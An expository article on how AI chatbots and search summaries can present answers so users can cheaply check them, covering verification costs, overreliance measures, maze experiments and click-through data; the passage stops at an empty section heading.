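# Designing AI answers so that users can see the cheapest useful check

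## What is a cheap check in an AI answer?

Chatbots and AI search engines write their answers using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Some answers are wrong, and these usually read as smoothly as the right ones. To tell them apart, a user has to look at something outside the answer. Designers can make this easier by providing a link, a quoted passage, a pin on a map or an entry in an official register. Whether people then look and whether they catch more errors when they do are separate questions, and a few definitions are needed to distinguish them.

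Suppose someone asks an assistant where a certain company has its office. The assistant could answer in three ways:

- "The office is at 12 Mill Street, according to official records."
- The same sentence, with a link to the home page of the agency that keeps the company register.
- The same sentence, with a map pin at 12 Mill Street and a link to the company's entry in the register.

The wording never changes, so the three answers are true or false together. They differ in what the reader can do next.

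A *claim* is a statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. The Mill Street sentence contains two claims, that the office is there and that official records list it there. If the company moved to Mill Street and never updated its registration, only the first claim is true.

A *check* is an action by which the user compares a claim with something other than the answer's own words. Rereading the answer and finding it plausible doesn't count. The *cost* of a check is the time and effort it takes to get from noticing the check to reaching a verdict. If the answer states the claim without a link, the user has to work out which register to consult, find it, search it, and pick the right company from several with similar names. A link to the agency's home page saves the first part of that work. A link to the register entry leaves only one line to read.

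*Diagnostic power* is the probability that a check exposes the error when the claim is wrong. An easy check can have little of it, as the map pin shows. If three of ten wrong addresses do not exist and the other seven are real buildings that belong to somebody else, a glance at the map exposes at most three, a diagnostic power of at most 0.3. The register entry exposes all ten if the register is up to date. The *cheapest useful check* is the one that takes the least effort among those with enough diagnostic power to be worth doing. For most people asking about this office, that is the register entry, even though the pin is quicker.

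Both links in the example are *source links*, meaning links to a page or document offered as support, wherever on the page they open. Only the link to the register entry is also an *exact-passage link*, which opens a source at the words, table cell or record that bears on the claim. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that provides such links for scientific papers. It splits a cited sentence into single claims, and a button opens the source document at the relevant passage and highlights it. The prototype works on *grounded answers*, which a system generates from retrieved documents or records it can point to. Experimenters have mostly tested citations and passages of this kind. They have studied map pins and official records far less, so applying the findings to those involves some guesswork.

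Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, draw a distinction that works well for classifying the Mill Street answers. In their example, an assistant cites an agency's "official notice" for an application deadline. The phrase is a *verification signifier* because it suggests evidence without showing any. A link to the notice would be *material verification support*, which the user can inspect. An offer to look the notice up, or the user's freedom to ask for it, is a *verification pathway*, an action the user can take.

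"According to official records", with no link beside it, is only a signifier. Such wording is common. In the conversation records that Biswas and Lin analysed, appeals to outside authority outnumbered written-out web addresses by about 24 to 1. A user can open the home-page link, but the page holds nothing about this company. As Biswas and Lin note, a link lets users inspect a source but does not establish that the source supports the claim. Typing "are you sure?" is a pathway that takes almost no effort, but it leads back to the system that produced the claim, so it becomes a check only if the reply brings in something from outside that system. Biswas and Lin use the word more loosely and code any request for evidence or confirmation as "checking", because a transcript shows requests but not what the user read elsewhere.

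### Five places where a check can fail

A check catches an error only if the user notices the check, opens it, finds the relevant part, compares that part with the claim, and changes their mind. Some users stop at each of these steps.

The bare Mill Street sentence gives the user no visible way to check it. A numbered citation is visible, but Kambhamettu and colleagues argue that a number or label rarely shows what evidence the source contains, so a reader has little reason to think that citation is worth following.

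Some links can't be used to check an answer. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of signals that might help chatbot users judge factuality, recalled links that led to fake websites or to sites that didn't exist. Users are probably also more likely to check evidence when it is close to the claim. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could read the evidence beside the claim instead of following a link to another site, and about two thirds of them opened every document. The paper attributes this to the shorter path to the evidence, though it also mentions that the AI's explanations referred to the evidence explicitly, which may have prompted people to look.

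The reader then has to find the right lines. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 researchers who review papers for conferences. Of these, 63.1% struggled to locate the exact supporting passage in a cited work, and 40.4% had trouble getting access to the work. They were specialists checking citations in academic manuscripts, so an ordinary user with a chatbot's link to a long report is unlikely to have an easier time. Although the agency's home page opens without trouble, it fails here too because the address isn't on it.

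Users can also look at evidence without checking whether it supports the claim. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface for reviewing the work of web agents, AI systems that browse and click on a user's behalf. Participants reached correct verdicts faster with it than with the baseline, but some mainly looked at whether the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted its answer without examining whether those actions were correct. In one case in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rated a chatbot's references favourably although most of the references offered general guidelines and did not deal with teaching, the topic in question.

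Comparing a claim with its cited source can be hard even for a diligent reader, because the source often supports only part of the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, includes an audit of 4,649 citations whose identifiers all led to real sources. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%.

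Finally, a user can do all of this and still keep the wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 4 of the 30 instances where a participant checked sources, the final answer still matched ChatGPT's wrong one. That count combines people who misread a source, people whose source didn't help, and people who understood the source but deferred to ChatGPT anyway.

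The losses multiply. If four users in five get past each step, the share who get past all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, and that is with a source that exposes the error perfectly. (The four in five is invented. Nobody should expect the steps to be equally hard.)

Most measurements in the research cover only part of this chain. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates evaluate answers from nine chat systems and logged how often they hovered over references or clicked on them. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. A click shows that somebody opened a source, but not whether they read it, compared it with the answer or made a decision. Hovering is at best a rough sign of noticing, and Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that mouse data may be an incomplete proxy for attention.

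A trust rating measures none of the five steps. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the output. People may check a system they think highly of, or be in too much of a hurry to check one they distrust. To learn whether checks work, researchers have to include wrong answers and record which ones people reject. Irons and colleagues did this with details that an AI had extracted from science news articles, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong. For one article, the correct location of the research was Scotland, and the planted error was Alberta, Canada. Accept-or-reject verdicts capture the combined result of all five steps, but they don't show at which step a participant who accepted Alberta went wrong.

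### Correct, supported, easy to check

An answer can be correct, it can have the support of its source, and it can be easy to check. Any of these can hold without the other two, as three more versions of the Mill Street answer show:

- **Correct only.** The office really is at 12 Mill Street, but the link leads to a long news story that never mentions the address, and the register charges a fee.
- **Supported only.** Page 212 of a scanned annual report gives 12 Mill Street, as the answer does. The company has since moved, and the reader has to leaf through the scan to find the page.
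- **Easy to check only.** The link opens at the register entry, and the entry reads 21 Mill Street. The answer is wrong, its source contradicts it, and the reader can see as much in seconds.

The last of these is the case that a cheap check exists for.

Researchers often deliberately measure support alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tells its raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and to judge only whether the answer represents it accurately. A wrong answer can therefore carry a correct citation when the document itself is false, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out. The system in *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) ties every finding in a generated news story to a web source or to the line of code that produced the number, and the paper describes the result as traceability rather than factual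 correctness.

More accurate models also don't necessarily give answers that are easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define *error verifiability* as how well an answer's justification lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. On five sets of test questions, the most accurate of the seven models they compared tended to rank among the lowest on this measure.

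Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their best example is a maze in which the AI reports that a way through exists and highlights the route. Following the route with a finger takes far less effort than solving the maze. They point out that if the highlighted route runs into a wall, another route may still exist. A failed check can therefore show that the support is missing without showing that the claim is false, as when a user's register link opens on the wrong company.

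### Counting what users accept and reject

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Two rates measure how close a user comes to appropriate reliance. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers the user rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers the user rejects. The table shows how four imaginary users handle the same 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong.

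| User | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Checks, but is easily alarmed | 8 | 2 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |
| Checks accurately | 8 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 2% | 96 |

A user who accepts every answer gets 90 verdicts right but catches no errors, which is why Zhu and colleagues give right and wrong answers equal weight in their measure. The easily alarmed user catches eight errors but gets fewer verdicts right overall. Which of the two did better depends on how much harm accepting an error does compared with rejecting a right answer.

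The catch rate alone is also misleading, since rejecting answers by coin flip would catch half the errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat detecting faulty AI output as a problem in signal detection theory, which measures a user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general suspicion. The first measure, sensitivity, is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity is 0 for the coin, about 2.1 for the easily alarmed user and about 2.9 for the accurate one. The second measure, the criterion, is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], and it is higher for users who are more reluctant to reject answers.

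An interface can shift people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to decide whether a theme was present. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked without AI. Source links could plausibly have a similar effect, making users readier to believe every claim, and a study that reported only accuracy would not show this.

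Terminology varies across papers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the "false alarm rate" as the probability of accepting *incorrect* advice, counted only where the person had first disagreed with the AI. A high rate in that paper indicates overreliance, whereas in the table above it indicates needless suspicion.

Appropriate reliance is also a flawed measure, because the user who accepts everything relies appropriately on 90 answers without having judged any of them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 10 used a stricter approach, which asks people for their own answer first and then looks at the cases where the AI's advice differs from it. That works for a quiz, but someone who asks a chatbot for a company's address usually has no answer to start from. For answers of that kind, the catch rate and the false alarm rate,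 read together, are more practical.

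## When is a check worth the user's effort?

A check takes time on every answer but pays off only on the wrong ones. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong and L the loss from acting on it when it is. Someone who never checks loses p × L per claim on average. Someone who always checks pays the cost c each time, and still suffers the loss whenever the claim is wrong and the check misses the error. That happens with probability p × (1 − d), where d is the check's diagnostic power, so the average loss with checking is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting this from p × L leaves p × d × L − c, and a check is therefore worth making if

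p × d × L > c.

Loss and cost have to be in the same unit. For small errands, seconds work well.

### A wasted trip, counted in seconds

Suppose an assistant gives the address of a repair shop, and there is a 3% chance that it is wrong. A wrong address wastes half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, on a trip. The user knows roughly which part of town the shop is in, so a glance at a map pin exposes six wrong addresses in ten. Checking the pin exposed a smaller share on Mill Street, where most of the wrong addresses were real buildings. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

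| Check | d | c (seconds) | Average saving, p × d × L | Net gain | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map pin beside the answer | 0.6 | 5 | 32.4 | +27.4 | 0.46% |
| The same map, reached through the shop's home page | 0.6 | 60 | 32.4 | −27.6 | 5.6% |
| Link that opens the shop's contact page at the address | 0.9 | 12 | 48.6 | +36.6 | 0.74% |
| Phone call to the shop | 0.95 | 180 | 51.3 | −128.7 | 10.5% |

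The first two rows of the table lead to the same map, but reaching it from the home-page link takes 55 seconds more clicking than using the pin. The extra time makes that check not worth doing, so a user is sensible to ignore the link. The pin is the cheapest useful check in the table, but the contact page has the greatest net gain, even though it takes more than twice as long.

A slower check is worthwhile only if the extra errors it catches justify the extra time. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same comparison for chains of AI agents. The phone call catches five more of every hundred wrong addresses than the contact page does, but takes 168 seconds longer. At p = 3%, the call is the better choice only if a wrong address would waste more than 168 / (0.03 × 0.05) = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours. The call might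 therefore be worthwhile for someone flying in to collect a repaired cello, but not for someone driving across town.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the pin makes the user doubt 2% of the correct addresses, and the user spends five minutes searching needlessly each time, false alarms add an average of 0.97 × 0.02 × 300, or about 6 seconds, per address. This reduces the pin's net gain from 27 seconds to about 21.

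For someone short of time, the right measure is gain per second, not net gain. With twenty such addresses and two minutes to spare, a user could look at all twenty pins in 100 seconds and save 648 seconds on average, or open ten contact pages in 120 seconds and save 486. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed in the 1990s, starts from this rate. Based on ecologists' models of how animals look for food, it assumes that people try to maximise R = G / (T_B + T_W), where G is the value of the information they gain, T_B is the time they spend getting to sources, and T_W is the time they spend inside them, which an exact-passage link reduces. They choose where to go by cues such as the wording of a link, known as information scent, which a bare citation number almost entirely lacks. They leave a source when they expect to do better elsewhere.

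Engineers made a similar assumption when they modeled people who supervise machines. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes these models, in which how likely an operator is to look at a piece of information depends on its expected value and the effort needed to get to it.

### Testing the rule on mazes

The main experimental support comes from puzzles rather than chatbots. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and the AI suggested one. In most of the studies it was wrong on 20% of the mazes, making it about as accurate as people working alone (83.5% correct in pilot tests). Some participants saw only the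 suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference to overreliance in a 10 × 10 maze, where people can easily find the exit themselves (0.16, 95% interval −1.68 to 2.17), but reduced it in a 50 × 50 maze (1.74, 0.89 to 2.76). These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, and a positive one means more overreliance without the highlighted route. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the 25 × 25 maze, but the result there was inconclusive (0.92, −0.31 to 2.08).

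The second study is the closest parallel to the two ways of reaching the map. It gave people the same information as the highlighted route, but in words ("left, left, up, right"), so they had to do more work to trace the route through the maze themselves. Overreliance was 1.63 higher than with the highlighted route in both the medium and the hard mazes, and no lower than with no route at all.

In the third study, the route was coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall, which made the AI's mistakes hard to miss. Overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. If their decisions were independent, a true overreliance rate of 5% would still produce an observed rate of 0% about one time in ten.

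In the fourth study, 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher reward reduced overreliance by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46), and the highlighted route reduced it by 2.47. These figures come from separate models, so the comparison is rough, but making the check easier seems to have reduced overreliance more than multiplying the reward by fifty.

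In the last study, 76 people repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze that also included the route, for fewer credits. The lower amount changed after each choice until it settled near the point where the person had no preference. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written one. This difference is worth less than two cents, but it shows that people will accept less money to save effort.

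The second and third studies are imperfect evidence for the rule, because a blue line through a wall may catch the eye of someone who never decided to check. Lower overreliance could therefore mean that more people checked or that the same people checked more successfully. The bonus study doesn't have this problem, because the screen looked the same at both rates of pay. All five studies varied only the effort of checking and the reward, so none tested how people respond to a change in p. The value of d was close to 1 by design, since a wrong route always hit a wall. Few source links reveal errors that reliably, and it would take experiments on exact passages to show whether they have a similar effect.

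A later study of how people oversee AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), found similar reasoning outside the laboratory. Participants said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority output unchecked, and one admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. These are self-reports, and some participants also described lapses they hadn't noticed at the time, which deliberate choice would not explain.

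*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller mathematical model of the rule, in which a worker hands a task to an AI and redoes it after catching an error. Its formula has the same shape as p × d × L − c, with L replaced by (b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w. Here b is the benefit of success, ℓ the loss from failure, p_w the chance that the worker gets the task right unaided and C_w the effort of redoing it. With the paper's illustrative values of 14 for b + ℓ and 0.75 for p_w, and a C_w of 2.5, catching an error is worth 8 rather than 14. Similarly, spotting a wrong address is worth less to a user who then struggles to find the right one.

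### Do explanations help only when people can verify the answer?

The maze results fit Fok and Weld's broader argument about why showing people an AI's reasons so often fails to improve their decisions. They sorted 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer and the team did no better. In three more, the team did better, but showing just the AI's answer and its confidence also worked, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the remaining five, which include the maze studies, people could verify the answer and the team did better.

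The kind of explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the answer without reading everything else. Two of Fok and Weld's examples use highlighted text. In the first, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, which settles the question. In the second, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the rest of the review to check the answer.

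The 29 results are weaker support than the neat split suggests, because Fok and Weld could already see the experiments' published outcomes when they decided which explanations "enable verification". Among written rationales, they counted one for questions about a long document as unverifiable, but interactive ones in two other question-answering experiments as verifiable. These classifications may be right, but a fairer test would have people classify the explanations before seeing any results. The maze studies come closer to this, since Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance.

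Those studies also show that being able to verify an answer isn't enough. The route in a 10 × 10 maze is verifiable, but showing it made no detectable difference because solving the maze is as easy as checking the route. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree and asking how much an explanation reduces the effort of verification. For instance, they conjecture, but did not test, that if the question is which of three exits is nearest, showing the shortest paths to all three will help, while showing the path to only one won't.

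An explanation can help even when it doesn't let the user verify the AI's answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld grant this exception but think it is rare, because an AI often reaches a wrong answer for a plausible reason. Even a doctor who spots the stray mark doesn't know whether the patient has cancer, and has to start from the beginning. Once users reject an AI's answer, their accuracy depends on their own ability. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, and both can always tell whether an AI with 10% accuracy is right. With the AI's help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%.

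Despite these objections, the argument mostly holds for answers about single facts. It is less useful when no check could settle the question, as when an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether each answer turns out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is the better strategy, even when that answer turns out to be wrong. The same reasoning applies to the checking rule. A user who skips a 60-second check on a 3% risk of wasting half an hour, and then wastes the half hour, has overrelied by the usual definition but was still right to skip the check.

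### Why people depart from the rule

Nobody knows p exactly, and people have poor ways of guessing it, such as asking how hard the question would be for a person. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that the features of a task that predict human performance need not predict an AI's. People who rely on them can trust the AI too much on easy questions, then overcorrect when it gets one wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lowered their estimate of accuracy more after an error on an easy task than on a hard one.

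Models still make errors on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the least consistent of the 18 scored 18.6%. A user's p therefore depends heavily on which model is answering.

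An error rate of 2% to 4% is close to the 3% in the shop example. Checking the map pin saves about 17 seconds at 2% and about 38 at 4%, while going through the home page loses time at either rate. Ordinary easy questions probably go wrong less often than this, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so someone who assumes the same error rate for every question will check too many text answers and too few answers about pictures.

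People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident, but still gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar pattern in research on automated diagnosis, where people depend more on a system when it is more reliable, but not as much more as the improvement warrants.

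Users also misjudge d. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Similarly, a user who opens a company's home page and sees a professional-looking site has spent some effort on a check with a d near zero.

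Other users don't consider whether a check is worth the effort because they haven't noticed that one exists. Designers can make checks easier to notice, but they have less influence over who bears the loss from an error. An employee who forwards a wrong figure may save ten minutes while a client loses thousands of pounds. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort against that benefit, so a worker can follow the rule perfectly and still check far less than the employer would like.

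### When errors become rare

As p falls, checking eventually stops being worthwhile, and the switch can be abrupt. Suppose the map pin is the only check available. If 0.5% of addresses are wrong, looking at the pin is just worth the effort, so sensible users look and make two wasted trips per thousand addresses. If the error rate falls to 0.4%, they stop looking, and wasted trips double to four per thousand. The users are still slightly better off because they save five seconds on every address. But if the wasted trips fall on someone else, the more accurate AI has made that person worse off. Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this tension in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters supported the model, as those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than those whose AI was 75% accurate.

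Paying people to check AI answers gets more expensive as the AI's errors become rarer. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider reviewers who earn a reward for each correct final answer and whose employer can't see their effort. If the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), that effort raises the chance of earning the reward by only p × q(e). To sustain the same effort when errors fall from 3% to 0.3%, the employer has to offer ten times the reward. Yin and colleagues prove that the expected cost of any payment linear in accuracy grows at least as fast as 1/p. They show that the cost also grows for every other payment based only on accuracy, although the guaranteed growth is slower. They propose planting wrong AI answers in a known share of the tasks and paying a bonus for catching them,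 so that the incentive depends on that share and not on p. This suits an employer who controls what reviewers see and can remove the planted errors afterwards, but planting errors such as invented addresses in a public chatbot's answers would make the chatbot worse.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are paying attention. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes of seven students did worse, because most students tended towards the same mistake. The task involved no AI answers, so the figure doesn't carry over to users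 checking links. If the tendency does carry over, d falls along with p, and the benefit of a check shrinks faster than the error rate.

People are more likely to miss failures they don't expect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes a more extreme case, in which operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of a failure.

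There are two ways to counter this without making the AI less accurate. One is to make the rare cases more common in practice. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20% but changed the practice images on which people received feedback. When half of the practice images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled ones. The other is to make errors more predictable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know what to check. If users know only that an assistant gets 0.3% of addresses wrong, they have no reason to open the map pin. If they also know that nearly all of those errors concern shops that have moved in the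 past year, the pin is worth opening only for those shops.

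## How often do people check AI answers now?

People rarely open the source links in the AI-written summaries that Google puts at the top of many results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that users clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

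The figures come from 900 US adults who agreed to install an app that tracks their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. The app recorded web addresses, not mouse clicks, so Pew inferred a click whenever the next page the person visited matched a link on the results page. To get those links, Pew ran every search again in April and collected at most three sources per summary, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more. The count therefore probably misses some clicks, but even if it missed two out of three, the true rate would be only 3%.

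Pew's comparison of search pages with and without a summary doesn't show that summaries make people click less, because the two groups of pages came from different kinds of searches. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of one- or two-word searches, and many people who type a single word just want to reach a particular site.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with US desktop users. For two weeks, a browser extension hid Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, from 374 people chosen at random, while another 396 searched as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without. On searches that triggered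 no overview, the two groups behaved alike. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches, and over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

AI answers lead people to visit fewer outside pages. We don't know how many of the remaining visits were checks, partly because Agarwal and Sen counted clicks from anywhere on the page and did not report clicks inside the overview separately. Someone who reads the overview and then opens an ordinary result may be checking the overview, perhaps more independently than someone who opens one of the overview's own sources.

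The two studies found different overall click rates. In Agarwal and Sen's data, people who searched as usual clicked through to an outside site on 28% of searches with an overview and 50% of searches without one. Pew's rates were 9% and 15%. Because Pew's rates are about a third as high in both cases, the difference probably comes from how the studies counted and who took part (Agarwal and Sen accepted only active desktop users) rather than from AI. The 1% figure is therefore best read as "very few".

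People may click through to outside sites even less from chatbots than from search pages. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. This group averaged 0.36 clicks to outside sites per session, compared with 0.52 per search in the group that searched as usual, even though a session could include several questions. Many participants dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

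In Ouyang and Narechania's comparison of nine chat systems, 12 students were told to judge whether each answer was accurate. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Ordinary users don't get such instructions, so everyday rates are probably lower.

### What users type back

Biswas and Lin studied chat records and found that users visibly checked or challenged the AI's answer in 28.7% of relevant exchanges. The records came from ShareChat, which holds conversations that users of several chatbots had made public, and WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to have them collected. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs, and had a language model label the messages. They used "checking" loosely for any request for evidence or confirmation, "challenging"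 for disputing the answer or offering a correction, and "accepting" for simply carrying on. The 28.7% is a share of the 368,644 pairs that remained after they set aside messages that didn't engage with a checkable claim or recommendation.

That number is surprisingly high next to Pew's 1%, but the two measure different things. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches outside the chat, so a user who opens three sources and then asks the next question counts as accepting the answer, while one who types "are you sure?" counts as checking it. The sample also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including the last one before a satisfied user closed the chat.

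A challenge doesn't always mean the user has checked the answer, either. A programmer who writes that the code crashes has tested it by running it, but someone who objects to the tone has only compared the answer with their own taste. After a message in which the user accepted an answer, 10.1% of the next messages were challenges and 8.2% were requests for support for the answer.

The questioning was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers at least 70% of the time. This group included 14.0% of conversations that opened with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. Users often see technical advice fail without doing any extra work, so the checking rule predicts roughly this difference. Higher stakes or a higher error rate could also explain it.

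The 24-to-1 ratio of appeals to authority to web addresses comes from the same answers, of which 31.9% were flagged as invoking an outside authority and 1.33% contained a written-out address. In a check of about 20 flagged answers, only two thirds invoked an authority, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% understates what users saw, because the saved records often omit source panels. For example, Perplexity, an AI search engine, displays its sources beside the answer, but only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a written-out address. Answers probably do invoke authorities more often than they show them, but the size of that gap on users' screens is uncertain.

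On the same platform, users more often questioned answers that included a web address. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high after such answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. The links may have made people more careful, but suspicious users are also the ones who ask for links, and observational records can't separate the two explanations.

### What people say they do

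In surveys, people report checking AI answers much more often. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked on its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

A UK study by the polling company Ipsos and the publishers' trade association asked people what they would do after an AI answer. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The trade association has a stake in these findings because its members lose money when people don't click.

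The newest survey, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Most respondents don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% always or often clicked through, according to Press Gazette, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
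|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary in which the user clicked on a source inside it | 1% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches with an AI Overview in which the user clicked through to any outside site | 28% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate on references for the system with the most clicks | about 12% |
| Biswas and Lin | Replies to checkable answers that ask for support or dispute the answer | 28.7% |
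| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People who saw AI search answers and say they always or often click on the links | 33% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click on at least one media link | 26% |
| Press Gazette | People who use chatbots for news and say they always or often click through | 42% |

The survey figures are shares of people, while Pew's is a share of visits. That explains some of the difference, since people can click "often" by their own standards and still ignore most of the summaries they see, but it can't plausibly explain all of it. Suppose that only the 33% who say they click always or often ever did so, and that they saw as many summaries as everybody else. Pew's 1% would then mean that they clicked on only 3% of the summaries they saw. The Reuters Institute calls its results "broadly in line" with web-tracking data, which seems to overstate the agreement. People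 probably remember the few times they clicked better than the many times they didn't, and they may also give the answer that sounds responsible. Some may have counted clicks on ordinary results.

### Clicks that aren't checks

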